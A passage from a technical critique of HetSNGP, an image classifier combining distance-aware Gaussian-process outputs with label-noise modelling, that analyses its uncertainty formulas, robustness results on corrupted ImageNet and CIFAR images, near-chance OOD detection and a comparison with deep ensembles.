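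The confidence falls much further if the mean shrinks as well. With a mean difference of 0.5, the distant image with a clear label gets a confidence of 0.60. Without any variance it would be 0.62, so the smaller mean causes nearly all of the drop.

Far from the data, the mean logit returns to zero in an exact Gaussian process, but only approximately so with random Fourier features. The cosines of a very distant image are practically random relative to the trained weights, so its mean logit typically has a size of $\|\hat\beta\|/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of random features. SNGP uses 1,024 features for images, so this size is one thirty-second of the length of the weight vector. A length of 6.4 gives a harmless logit of about 0.2, but a length of 64 gives 2, as in the table. The ridge penalty limits this length, so its sign matters for behaviour far from the data. The argument also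 assumes that the image's features are distant from the data, which need not be true of a slightly blurred photograph.

Another remedy is a larger kernel amplitude. An amplitude of 5 raises the far-away variance from 1 to 25 and lowers the confidence for a clear label to about 0.65. Liu and colleagues fit this amplitude on held-out images, but HetSNGP's formulas have no amplitude. The softmax temperature can partly replace it, because dividing the logits by $\tau$ turns the confidence into

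$$\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

At the CIFAR temperature of 0.5 and a mean difference of 1, confidence for a clear label falls from 0.86 near the data to 0.77 far away. At the ImageNet temperature of 1.25 and a mean difference of 2.5, it falls only from 0.88 to 0.85. Both examples use the same ratio of mean difference to temperature as in the table.

Model variance alone would be a better OOD detection score than confidence. In the example, it is 0.05 near the data and 1 far away, whether or not the label is doubtful. HetSNGP can compute it directly from the features and the precision matrix. Fortuin and colleagues instead detect OOD inputs with the predictive uncertainty, which mixes model and data uncertainty.

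HetSNGP's ordinary prediction draws don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty either, since each draw changes both the output weights and the noise. Treating every draw as a separate model in the entropy formula would count label noise as disagreement between models. Splitting the entropy correctly requires holding each set of output weights fixed, averaging over many noise draws, and then comparing the averages for different weights.

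The model variance is also slightly too low where labels are doubtful, because the precision matrix uses probabilities computed from the mean logits, without the learned noise. With two classes and a probability of 0.5, every training image adds 0.25 to the precision in its direction. But if the label noise has a variance of 4, a label carries less information about the mean logit, and the sigmoid approximation gives a contribution of only about 0.10. For the 396 identical images in the SNGP example, the variance would be 0.025 instead of 0.01. The difference hardly matters with so many images, but it would matter more for a rare breed with a handful of doubtful labels.

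### Keeping the two variances apart

According to Fortuin and colleagues, this hierarchy is "the only design we found" that robustly separates the two uncertainties during training. They also considered putting the heteroscedastic noise directly into the Gaussian process's likelihood, and adding two separate random variables, one for each kind of uncertainty. They report that in these designs both parts could explain the same uncertainty, and the noise network usually accounted for as much of it as possible. The paper has no table comparing the designs, so readers cannot check how much worse the alternatives were or on which data.

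The explanation is also mathematically puzzling, because drawing $f$ first and then drawing $u$ around it gives the same distribution as adding independent noise to $f$. HetSNGP's formula for the logit is such a sum, so the hierarchy alone does not distinguish the model from one that adds two variables.

The training procedure is a more likely reason for the difference. HetSNGP fits the noise while the output weights have a single value and computes the model variance from a formula afterwards, so the noise does not compete with a second variance during training. But this order does not guarantee that the two uncertainties are separated correctly. If the mean logits are wrong for a training image, training can still lower the loss by fitting the error as label noise, as Englesson and colleagues showed for their related model. The experiment with weight draws during training is the closest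 test of this explanation, because both variances can affect the loss. Accuracy was the same in that experiment, but accuracy does not show whether the uncertainty was attributed to the right source.

Other models also represent both kinds of uncertainty. Posterior Network (Charpentier et al., 2020) predicts a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class probabilities. Its spread represents model uncertainty, and the probabilities drawn from it represent data uncertainty. Fortuin and colleagues object that such models generally cannot represent correlated uncertainty between particular classes, and that Posterior Network needs more computing resources as the number of classes grows. They suggest that DUQ or DUE could replace SNGP inside HetSNGP, but they did not test this.

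### Tests on synthetic data

Fortuin and colleagues first tested distance awareness by training the networks on two-dimensional data, using half-moons like those in the SNGP tests and a mixture of Gaussian clusters. They kept one further cluster out of the training data. The plain network and the heteroscedastic classifier were confident on this unseen cluster, while SNGP and HetSNGP were highly uncertain. Posterior Network's uncertainty grew with distance from the training data, but too slowly to flag points close to it. These results support the argument that learning label noise does not replace distance awareness.

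The other test had three classes arranged as concentric circles, with a different amount of label noise in each. The accuracies were:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 80.4% |
| SNGP | 84.1% |
| Heteroscedastic | 85.3% |
| HetSNGP | 86.6% |

Fortuin and colleagues attribute the result to label noise, since the plain network and SNGP fitted the shape of the noisy labels while the heteroscedastic classifier and HetSNGP recovered the circles. But SNGP does not model label noise and still gains 3.7 points over the plain network, more than half of HetSNGP's 6.2, so much of the improvement could come from regularisation. The gains also overlap, because SNGP's 3.7 points and the heteroscedastic classifier's 4.9 add up to 8.6, more than HetSNGP gains. The paper gives one figure per network with no measure of spread, and describes HetSNGP as on par with the heteroscedastic classifier.

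The half-moons test examines distance from the data, and the circles test examines label noise, but neither includes points that are both far from the data and uncertain in their labels. The synthetic experiments therefore omit the case where HetSNGP should have the clearest advantage over both of its parts.

### What the extra noise costs

The label noise accounts for almost all of HetSNGP's extra computing time. Fortuin and colleagues timed a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with the 21,843 classes of ImageNet-21k:

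| Network | Training, ms per image | Evaluation, ms per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.72 | 1.08 |
| SNGP | 4.74 | 1.08 |
| Heteroscedastic | 6.09 | 1.37 |
| HetSNGP | 6.13 | 1.38 |

HetSNGP takes 28% longer than the plain network at evaluation, although it performs only 7% more arithmetic operations. In their ImageNet-21k experiments, Fortuin and colleagues left out spectral normalisation and used the single value $\hat\beta$ for prediction as well, because drawing the output weights made the model underfit. The timings may therefore not include the time those draws take.

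They also varied the number of draws on ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

| Draws | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.4% | 1.342 | 0.222 |
| 25 | 77.2% | 0.949 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 77.2% | 0.916 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 0.922 | 0.036 |
| 5,000 | 76.3% | 0.961 | 0.041 |

Five draws are clearly too few, and more than 100 bring no benefit. The result for 5,000 draws is odd because a more precise average should not reduce accuracy by almost a point. Either the noisier gradients from fewer draws help training, or the results vary this much between runs, in which case the table can't be used to rank the settings between 25 and 5,000. The number of shared noise sources had little effect, with accuracies of 77.2% for two and 76.6% for 50.

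### Predictions without random draws

SNGP can already replace the draws with a formula called the mean-field approximation, which Liu and colleagues found performed about as well as sampling. The formula can still be inaccurate when there are many classes. Suppose one of 1,000 classes has a mean logit of 10, the others have a mean logit of 0, and the logits vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Without the variance, the leading class has a probability of 0.96. Averaging over random draws lowers this to about 0.90, but the mean-field formula gives 0.83. The formula shrinks the leading logit as if the variance of every class mattered equally, although the noise in the other 999 logits largely averages out in the softmax sum.

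Mucsányi and colleagues change the classifier so that a better formula becomes possible. They replace the exponential in the softmax with either the sigmoid or the normal cumulative distribution function, written $F$ here. For logits with means $\mu_c$ and variances $\sigma_c^2$, the second choice gives

$$p_c \approx \frac{F\bigl(\mu_c/\sqrt{1+\sigma_c^2}\bigr)}{\sum_j F\bigl(\mu_j/\sqrt{1+\sigma_j^2}\bigr)}$$

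Each term is the exact average of $F$ over the noise. The only approximation is dividing the average numerator by the average sum instead of averaging the ratio. This is exact if the sum is the same in every draw, and the error is small if the sum varies little. The sigmoid version also needs the approximation from the two-class example.

The formula requires one calculation per class, while the computation for sampling grows with both the number of classes and the number of draws. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that 1,000 draws add about 7% to the computing time of a ResNet-50, and a larger percentage for the small networks on embedded devices. They argue that, for a fixed amount of computation, the sampling error grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes.

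In a comparison on ImageNet, using a network with a Laplace approximation for its output weights and the sigmoid, the formula gave an ECE of 0.010 and sampling with 1,000 draws gave 0.015. Sampling had already settled at 0.015 with 100 draws, so the formula's lower ECE comes from an error in computing the average that happens to improve calibration. With the normal function, the two approaches were practically equal, at 0.0114 for the formula and 0.0118 for sampling.

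Mucsányi and colleagues also approximate the spread of the class probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, which lets them split the uncertainty into its two parts without sampling. On lightly corrupted ImageNet photographs, the Dirichlet gave the best OOD detection for each of their three best networks, but the differences were small. For the sigmoid network, the AUROC was 0.639 with the Dirichlet and 0.632 with sampling.

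Their networks also beat or matched softmax networks in accuracy and calibration, but the averaging method was not the only difference. They trained the new networks with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, much like the sigmoid outputs in Collier and colleagues' ImageNet experiment. This loss improved the underlying networks even without noise in the logits.

The formula has a clear disadvantage for HetSNGP because it uses the variance of each logit but ignores the covariances between logits. Noise that moves the two terriers' logits in opposite directions would give the same prediction as noise that moves them together, so the model could no longer limit its uncertainty to the two breeds. The loss in accuracy might be small, since correlations between classes contributed only 0.6 of the 2.6 points that Collier and colleagues gained on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues tested their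 formulas with SNGP and the heteroscedastic classifier separately, but not with HetSNGP.

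## How does the joint model perform on corrupted and adversarially hard images?

Fortuin and colleagues compared HetSNGP with each of its two component methods and with a plain network on real photographs. They trained all four from random starting weights, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and repeated each experiment ten times. Each table cell lists the average accuracy, NLL and, for the ImageNet sets, ECE, in that order.

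| Test images | Plain | Heteroscedastic | SNGP | HetSNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% / 0.79 | 80.7% / 0.78 | 79.7% / 0.76 | 79.9% / 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 45.5% / 2.89 | 44.7% / 3.13 | 46.6% / 2.34 | 47.1% / 2.57 |
| ImageNet | 75.9% / 0.95 / 0.033 | 77.1% / 0.91 / 0.033 | 75.7% / 0.95 / 0.014 | 76.9% / 0.93 / 0.033 |
| ImageNet-C | 41.9% / 3.08 / 0.096 | 42.4% / 3.20 / 0.111 | 42.0% / 2.97 / 0.046 | 42.8% / 3.00 / 0.085 |
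| ImageNet-A | 0.6% / 8.10 / 0.421 | 1.0% / 7.94 / 0.436 | 0.7% / 7.18 / 0.356 | 1.6% / 7.11 / 0.401 |
| ImageNet-R | 22.9% / 5.91 / 0.239 | 23.5% / 5.76 / 0.251 | 23.0% / 5.34 / 0.175 | 23.2% / 5.45 / 0.225 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.8% / 1.60 / 0.077 | 64.8% / 1.58 / 0.084 | 63.7% / 1.55 / 0.041 | 64.7% / 1.56 / 0.080 |

HetSNGP has the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, the three sets on which Fortuin and colleagues claim that it outperforms the other methods. SNGP has the lowest ECE on all five ImageNet sets and the lowest NLL on all of them except clean ImageNet, where the heteroscedastic classifier is best, and ImageNet-A.

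### Accuracy on damaged pictures

HetSNGP classifies 42.8% of corrupted ImageNet images correctly, compared with 41.9% for the plain network. On CIFAR-100-C, the accuracies are 47.1% and 45.5%. These gains are small compared with what augmenting the training images can achieve. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, AugMix raised a plain network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by 11.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for HetSNGP here.

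The standard error, which is the uncertainty in an average over the ten runs, gives a rough check on whether these differences are due to chance. It is about 0.1 points for most of these accuracies and 0.2 for the heteroscedastic classifier on ImageNet-C. HetSNGP's 0.5-point lead over SNGP on CIFAR-100-C is about three and a half times the combined standard error, so different random starts are unlikely to explain it. Its 0.4-point lead over the heteroscedastic classifier on ImageNet-C is slightly less than twice the combined standard error and could be due to chance.

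A network that is better at ordinary photographs will usually be better at damaged ones too, without being any more robust. On ImageNet, HetSNGP beats the plain network by 1.0 point on clean photographs and by 0.9 on damaged ones. Dividing the second accuracy by the first shows how much each network retains:

| Network | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Heteroscedastic | 55.4% | 55.0% |
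| SNGP | 58.5% | 55.5% |
| HetSNGP | 58.9% | 55.7% |

On ImageNet, the four networks lose almost exactly the same share of their accuracy when images are corrupted. On CIFAR-100, HetSNGP is more robust than the plain network, because it is less accurate on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones. Most of this gain in robustness comes from the SNGP part.

### Confidence on damaged pictures

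Modelling label noise undoes most of SNGP's improvement in calibration. On ImageNet-C, SNGP lowers the plain network's ECE from 0.096 to 0.046, while HetSNGP lowers it only to 0.085. On clean photographs, HetSNGP's ECE is 0.033, the same as the plain network's.

The ECE also gives an estimate of each network's average confidence. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, which is typical on corrupted images, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence on ImageNet-C is about 51.5% for the plain network, 53.5% for the heteroscedastic classifier, 46.6% for SNGP and 51.3% for HetSNGP. By this estimate, adding noise to SNGP's logits, as HetSNGP does, makes the network more confident.

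There are two plausible explanations for this result, which seems odd at first because noise in the logits should lower confidence. The first is that the label noise is present during training, so the network can learn larger mean logits to make up for it. The model variance is added only after training, and a variance of at most about 1 has less effect on large logits than on small ones. The second is that HetSNGP lacks SNGP's fitted kernel amplitude. Fortuin and colleagues tested neither explanation.

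As expected from the argument for combining the two methods, the heteroscedastic classifier has the best NLL of the four models on clean ImageNet images but the worst on ImageNet-C, at 3.20 against 3.08 for the plain network. It also has the worst NLL on CIFAR-100-C. A network that learns from familiar images how much noise to add can evidently become more overconfident than a plain one when the images change.

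HetSNGP comes second in NLL on both clean and damaged ImageNet photographs, which makes it a reasonable compromise for a user who expects a mixture. Let $q$ be the share of damaged photographs, with the same range of damage as in ImageNet-C. HetSNGP has a lower average NLL than SNGP if

$$0.927\,(1-q) + 2.997\,q \;<\; 0.947\,(1-q) + 2.970\,q$$

which holds for $q$ below about 43%. The same calculation with the heteroscedastic classifier's 0.912 and 3.200 shows that HetSNGP beats it for $q$ above about 7%. Between these limits HetSNGP has the best NLL of the four, though never by much. With a fifth of the photographs damaged, its average is 1.341, SNGP's is 1.352 and the heteroscedastic classifier's is 1.370.

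There is no such range on CIFAR-100, where SNGP has a lower NLL than HetSNGP on both clean and corrupted images. On the corrupted images, SNGP's NLL of 2.34 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 9.6% for the true class, compared with 7.7% for HetSNGP and 5.6% for the plain network. On the clean images, HetSNGP has the highest NLL of the four models, even though it is slightly more accurate than SNGP.

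On ImageNet-C, HetSNGP keeps three quarters of SNGP's improvement in NLL but only about a fifth of its improvement in ECE. This is partly because HetSNGP's higher accuracy also improves its NLL. The output layer that both networks share may also contribute by limiting the size of the logits, which prevents extreme mistakes that would greatly increase the NLL but hardly affect the ECE.

### ImageNet-A: from 0.6% to 1.6%

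On ImageNet-A, HetSNGP correctly classifies about 120 of the 7,500 photographs, more than twice as many as the plain network, which gets about 45 right. The standard errors are 0.1 percentage points or less, so random initialization does not explain the difference. The result is hard to interpret, however, because the set contains only photographs that two ResNet-50 networks got wrong, and all four networks here are variants of ResNet-50.

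Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 200 of 1,000 photographs, including 190 that both get wrong. On a test set filtered to the 200 photographs that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 5%. Filtering by B's mistakes instead reverses the scores. The network used for filtering scores lower even though the two are equally accurate on all 1,000 photographs.

Fortuin and colleagues' plain network is in nearly the same position as A. It has different random starting weights from the filtering networks but makes much the same mistakes, so its accuracy is close to zero by construction. Any change to the network that alters which images it gets wrong can raise the score, even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. DenseNet-121, which has no special treatment of uncertainty, scores 2%, which is higher than HetSNGP's score.

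HetSNGP makes fewer mistakes than the plain network on clean photographs and on ImageNet-V2, by about one point each, so some of its gain on ImageNet-A may be real improvement. Changing the network also doesn't automatically raise the score, since SNGP alters both the hidden layers and the output layer but reaches only 0.7%. A fairer test would filter new photographs with a network unrelated to any of the four, which would put all four at the same disadvantage.

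The filtering distorts the ECE even more. If a perfectly calibrated network gives 100 photographs a confidence of 60% and gets 60 of them right, removing those 60 leaves 40 with the same confidence and an accuracy of zero. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.60, although the network is as well calibrated as before.

When accuracy is near zero, the ECE nearly equals the average confidence. Estimated as before, the average confidence on ImageNet-A is about 43% for the plain network, 45% for the heteroscedastic classifier, 36% for SNGP and 42% for HetSNGP. A lower value here shows that a network is less confident when it is wrong, but a network with low confidence on every image would also score low.

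The NLL has the same problem. HetSNGP has the lowest of the four values, at 7.11, but SNGP achieves nearly all of the same improvement over the plain network, with 7.18 against 8.10. All four values are worse than the 6.9 that a uniform guess would score.

Fortuin and colleagues call ImageNet-C "near-OOD" and ImageNet-A "far-OOD", but a severely blurred ImageNet-C image may well be further from the training images than an unaltered ImageNet-A photograph. The results therefore don't show how the networks behave as inputs get further from the training images.

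### Renditions and new photographs

On ImageNet-R, the set of drawings, toys and other renditions, the heteroscedastic classifier is the most accurate at 23.5%, followed by HetSNGP at 23.2%, but all four networks are within 0.6 points of each other. HetSNGP lowers the plain network's NLL from 5.91 to 5.45, while SNGP lowers it to 5.34 and has a much better ECE. One would expect a network that models both uncertainties to do better here, because drawings clearly differ from the training data but keep its classes.

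The accuracies are also far below the 36.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same images. A likely reason is that Hendrycks and colleagues restricted the network's predictions to the 200 classes in the set, while Fortuin and colleagues allowed all 1,000. This doesn't affect the comparison between the four networks, but it means that these figures can't be compared with others from the literature. The same applies to DenseNet-121's 2% on ImageNet-A.

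On ImageNet-V2, Fortuin and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.7% for HetSNGP and 64.8% for the heteroscedastic classifier, a difference well within the standard errors. In the first version of their paper, they nevertheless state that HetSNGP is more accurate than its rivals on this set. The results look like those on the clean ImageNet photographs, as one would expect of a set so close to the original. Modelling label noise adds about a point of accuracy, SNGP adds nothing, and HetSNGP's ECE of 0.080 is slightly worse than the plain network's 0.077.

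### Do the two methods reinforce each other?

If model uncertainty and data uncertainty are complementary, a network that models both should gain at least as much accuracy as its two parts gain separately. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the plain network.

| Test images | Heteroscedastic | SNGP | Sum of the two | HetSNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
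| CIFAR-100-C | −0.8 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| ImageNet | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-C | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| ImageNet-A | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-R | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.0 | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

CIFAR-100-C provides the best evidence that the two methods complement each other. Modelling label noise alone lowers the score by 0.8 points, but adding it to SNGP raises the score by 0.5. HetSNGP therefore scores 1.3 points higher than the separate effects would predict, with a combined standard error of about 0.2. This fits the idea that a distance-aware output layer corrects for noise estimates that are wrong on unfamiliar images.

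The ImageNet results give much weaker support for the claim that the combination gains more than the sum of its parts. The excess over that sum on ImageNet-C is 0.3 points, about as large as its standard error. The effects are additive on clean photographs and ImageNet-V2, and on ImageNet-R the combination gains less than modelling label noise alone. The excess on ImageNet-A is larger than chance would produce, but changes in accuracy are hard to interpret on that set because it is filtered.

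Combining model and data uncertainty helps most on CIFAR-100, although ImageNet's noisy labels would lead one to expect a larger benefit there. The heteroscedastic classifier gains nothing on CIFAR-100 even with clean images, which suggests either that there is little label noise to model or that the method doesn't find it. The label noise may be acting as a regulariser during training, as it seems to do in part of Collier and colleagues' ImageNet experiments.

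On clean ImageNet photographs, HetSNGP is 0.2 points less accurate than the heteroscedastic classifier. Fortuin and colleagues attribute this to the more restricted output layer and spectral normalisation. SNGP is also 0.2 points less accurate than the plain network, so the distance-aware parts lower accuracy by about the same amount whether or not the model accounts for label noise. The heteroscedastic classifier is 1.2 points more accurate than the plain network, which is less than half the 2.6-point gain that Collier and colleagues found for the larger ResNet-152.

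### Detection close to guessing

The other claim for SNGP and HetSNGP is that they recognise images that belong to no known class. Fortuin and colleagues tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-100, using unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 or from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The researchers also tested Posterior Network, but only on CIFAR-100, where it classified 72.8% of the clean images correctly.

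| Network | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, Places365 | FPR95, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| Plain | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.442 | 0.935 |
| Posterior Network | 0.472 | 1.000 | 0.518 | 1.000 |
| Heteroscedastic | 0.496 | 0.957 | 0.420 | 0.958 |
| SNGP | 0.493 | 0.961 | 0.518 | 0.919 |
| HetSNGP | 0.499 | 0.955 | 0.525 | 0.910 |

HetSNGP performs on par with the best models, as Fortuin and colleagues conclude, but the best models do no better than chance. HetSNGP's highest AUROC, 0.525 on Places365, has a standard error of 0.038, so it is consistent with guessing. At the FPR95 threshold, HetSNGP accepts 91% of the scenes. Posterior Network accepts every unfamiliar picture from both collections.

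Other experiments show that detecting CIFAR-10 pictures with a CIFAR-100 classifier is difficult but feasible. Liu and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.80 with both a plain network and SNGP. On the *CIFAR 100* benchmark from PyTorch-OOD, an open-source library of detectors, the top softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.788 and the entropy of the prediction has 0.812. The benchmark's unfamiliar images may differ from those Fortuin and colleagues used, but these two scores, which are the most common, clearly work on a classifier of this kind.

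The problem is probably in the evaluation, because an error there would affect all five networks at once. The networks themselves are unlikely to be at fault, since Fortuin and colleagues' plain network is as accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images as Liu and colleagues' (80.8% and 80.4%) and has no special output layer that could have gone wrong.

The score can't just have been reversed, so that confident predictions count as uncertain ones, because that would turn an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20, and none of the values is that low. Different preprocessing is a more plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues normalised the unfamiliar images with the colour statistics of the training data, and a classifier can react unpredictably to images scaled in some other way. But CIFAR-10 images are so similar to CIFAR-100 images that a small change of scale should hardly matter. Preprocessing would explain the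 CIFAR-10 result only if there were a gross mistake, such as scaling the images twice.

The program may also have matched scores with the wrong images, which would bring every AUROC close to 0.5. The scatter between runs speaks against the simplest form of this error. If the scores were random numbers for 10,000 pictures from each collection, the AUROC would vary by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12\,nm}} = \sqrt{\frac{20{,}001}{12 \times 10{,}000^2}} \approx 0.004$$

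from run to run. A standard error over ten runs is the run-to-run variation divided by $\sqrt{10}$, so the four main networks' standard errors for CIFAR-10, 0.005 to 0.011, imply a variation of 0.016 to 0.035. Random scores would vary that much only if the program used a few hundred pictures from each collection, or fewer. On Places365 the variation is much larger. SNGP's standard error of 0.073 implies a spread of 0.23 around its average of 0.518, so that one run may give 0.3 and another 0.75. A properly working detector doesn't behave like this. In Liu and colleagues' test on house numbers, the AUROC of the same method varied by only 0.02.

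Whatever the cause, these figures can't be used to rank the networks or to judge whether label noise harms SNGP's ability to detect unfamiliar classes. Fortuin and colleagues have published their training and evaluation scripts. Rerunning the CIFAR script and saving each image's score would probably be enough to find the cause.

### How stable are the ImageNet results?

In Fortuin and colleagues' test of different numbers of noise draws, the run with 5,000 draws uses the settings they list for the main ImageNet experiment, so the two sets of results should differ only by chance.

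| Experiment | Draws | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, average of ten runs | 5,000 | 76.9% | 0.927 | 0.033 |
| Settings experiment | 5,000 | 76.3% | 0.961 | 0.041 |
| Settings experiment | 1,000 | 77.2% | 0.922 | 0.036 |
| Settings experiment | 250 | 76.9% | 0.927 | 0.031 |

The repeat doesn't agree very well with the ten-run average. A standard error of 0.1 points over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between single runs. The repeat's accuracy of 76.3% is then two standard deviations below the average, which is unusual but possible. The difference in NLL is harder to explain, since a standard error of 0.002 implies a standard deviation of about 0.006, and the repeat is 0.034 higher than the average. The random start alone can hardly cause a difference this large.

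Something else must have differed between the two experiments. Fortuin and colleagues may have used fewer draws than they list, since the main results match those for 250 or 1,000 draws better than those for 5,000, or they may have changed another setting, such as the learning rate. Either way, two versions of HetSNGP with the same description differ by 0.6 points in accuracy on clean photographs, which is more than HetSNGP's 0.4-point lead over the heteroscedastic classifier on ImageNet-C. The standard errors in the main comparison reflect only variation from the random start, so they understate the uncertainty.

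Seven shared noise sources gave the best result, with an accuracy of 77.4% and an NLL of 0.907. But the accuracies for all the numbers of sources tested lie within 0.8 points of each other, and accuracy varies by 0.3 points between runs, so the ranking may be mostly luck. Even two sources may be enough for 1,000 classes, because the network recomputes them for each image, and a single image rarely leaves more than a handful of classes in doubt.

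The softmax temperature matters more, at least at the extremes:

| Temperature | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76.3% | 0.973 | 0.051 |
| 0.8 | 76.6% | 0.929 | 0.037 |
| 1.25 | 77.2% | 0.922 | 0.036 |
| 2.0 | 77.2% | 0.941 | 0.031 |
| 3.0 | 76.7% | 0.983 | 0.026 |
| 5.0 | 72.9% | 1.392 | 0.352 |

Raising the temperature improves the ECE up to a point, but the NLL gets worse from 1.25 onwards. At a temperature of 5, the network is severely underconfident, with an average confidence of roughly 38% and an accuracy of 73%. None of the temperature, draw or noise-source settings that Fortuin and colleagues tried brings the ECE near SNGP's 0.014, so poor tuning of these settings is not a good explanation for HetSNGP's weaker calibration.

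All of these experiments used clean ImageNet photographs, so they show which settings work well on familiar images but not whether a different temperature would have helped on ImageNet-C.

### A comparison with the earlier SNGP results

Liu and colleagues also tested a plain network and SNGP on ImageNet-C and corrupted CIFAR-100 images, which provides a partial check. It doesn't cover HetSNGP or the heteroscedastic classifier, and it isn't independent, because the two teams share three authors and a software library.

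| Test | Network | Liu and colleagues | Fortuin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, accuracy | Plain | 40.5% | 41.9% |
| ImageNet-C, accuracy | SNGP | 41.1% | 42.0% |
| ImageNet-C, ECE | Plain | 0.103 | 0.096 |
| ImageNet-C, ECE | SNGP | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Damaged CIFAR-100, accuracy | Plain | 55.0% | 45.5% |
| Damaged CIFAR-100, accuracy | SNGP | 55.3% | 46.6% |

The two sets of experiments agree closely on calibration but less well on accuracy. In both, SNGP cuts the plain network's ECE on ImageNet-C by about half, which is the most dependable finding about any of the four networks on corrupted images. The plain network's accuracy on ImageNet-C differs by 1.4 points between the two sets, more than the 0.9 points that separate HetSNGP from the plain network within Fortuin and colleagues' experiment. A comparison within one experiment is more reliable than one between experiments,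 but only if the networks were treated equally.

It isn't clear that HetSNGP and its rivals were trained for the same number of epochs. Fortuin and colleagues took the settings for most of the rivals from the library but chose HetSNGP's themselves, training it for 270 epochs on ImageNet and 300 on CIFAR-100. Training length could matter, because longer training helped Collier and colleagues' full-covariance classifier more than their plain network. If any rival was trained for fewer epochs, part of HetSNGP's lead may come from its longer training.

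The difference on damaged CIFAR-100 pictures is much larger, at 9.5 points for the plain network, although the two teams' plain networks are almost equally accurate on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues used a Wide ResNet 28-10, and Fortuin and colleagues describe theirs as a WideResNet18, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap when accuracy on clean pictures is so similar. It is more likely that the damaged pictures differ, for example in the type or severity of corruption. Fortuin and colleagues' accuracy of 45.5% is close to the 44.4% that Hendrycks and colleagues found for ordinary training, averaged over four architectures. SNGP's effect on accuracy also differs, at 0.3 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment and 1.1 in Fortuin and colleagues', so HetSNGP's gain on CIFAR-100-C may also depend on which damaged pictures are used.

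## What do ensembles add?

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the probabilities of several plain networks. On ImageNet-C, HetSNGP is 0.9 percentage points more accurate than a single plain network. A deep ensemble is 3.0 points more accurate, although none of its networks models either kind of uncertainty.

To build one, a researcher trains $M$ copies of the same network on the whole training set. Each copy starts from different random weights and receives the images in a different random order. For a new image $x$, the program averages the softmax probabilities of all the copies:

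$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

Computing time and memory grow in proportion to $M$. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried 5 to 15 networks. Five were much better than one, and using more than ten helped little.

### Different networks that fit the same data

Suppose a training set has only three photographs of snow leopards, and each shows a spotted animal standing in snow. Network A learns to recognise the class by the spots and network B by the snow. Both classify every training photograph correctly. For a new photograph of a snow leopard on bare rock, network A gives the right class a probability of 0.95 and network B gives it 0.10. The average is 0.525, which reflects the uncertainty about which features identify a snow leopard when there are only three training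 examples.

SNGP can fail to capture this uncertainty. Its Laplace approximation fits one normal distribution around one trained set of output weights and keeps the hidden layers fixed. If those layers have learned to respond to spots and ignore the background, different output weights only change how much the spots count. Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge both limits for HetSNGP, which uses the same approximation, and propose an ensemble of HetSNGPs to cover the uncertainty about the hidden layers.

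The training loss is like a landscape over all possible weights, with valleys where the network fits the data well. Gillis and Trappenberg describe work by Fort and colleagues, who found that training runs from different random starts end in different valleys, separated by ridges of high loss. An ensemble samples several of these valleys, whereas the Laplace approximation describes the width of one.

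Averaging also improves the NLL for a purely mathematical reason. In the example, network A's NLL is 0.05 and network B's is 2.30, so their mean is 1.18. The NLL of the averaged prediction is only 0.64. Because the negative logarithm is a convex function, an ensemble's NLL can never be higher than the mean NLL of its members. For the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, the improvement equals the members' disagreement exactly:

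$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \text{Brier}(p_m, y) \;-\; \text{Brier}(\bar p, y) \;=\; \sum_k \text{Var}_m\bigl(p_m(k)\bigr)$$

The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, as it does here. There is no such guarantee for accuracy, although accuracy rose with every deep ensemble in the experiments below.

### Four networks on ImageNet

Fortuin and colleagues compared ensembles of four ResNet-50 networks for each of their methods. The last column gives each ensemble's gain in accuracy on ImageNet-C over a single network of the same kind.

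| Ensemble | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, ImageNet-C | NLL, ImageNet-C | Gain from ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.9% | 44.9% | 2.82 | +3.0 |
| Heteroscedastic | 79.5% | 44.9% | 2.93 | +2.5 |
| SNGP | 78.1% | 44.9% | 2.77 | +2.9 |
| HetSNGP | 79.7% | 45.8% | 2.75 | +3.0 |

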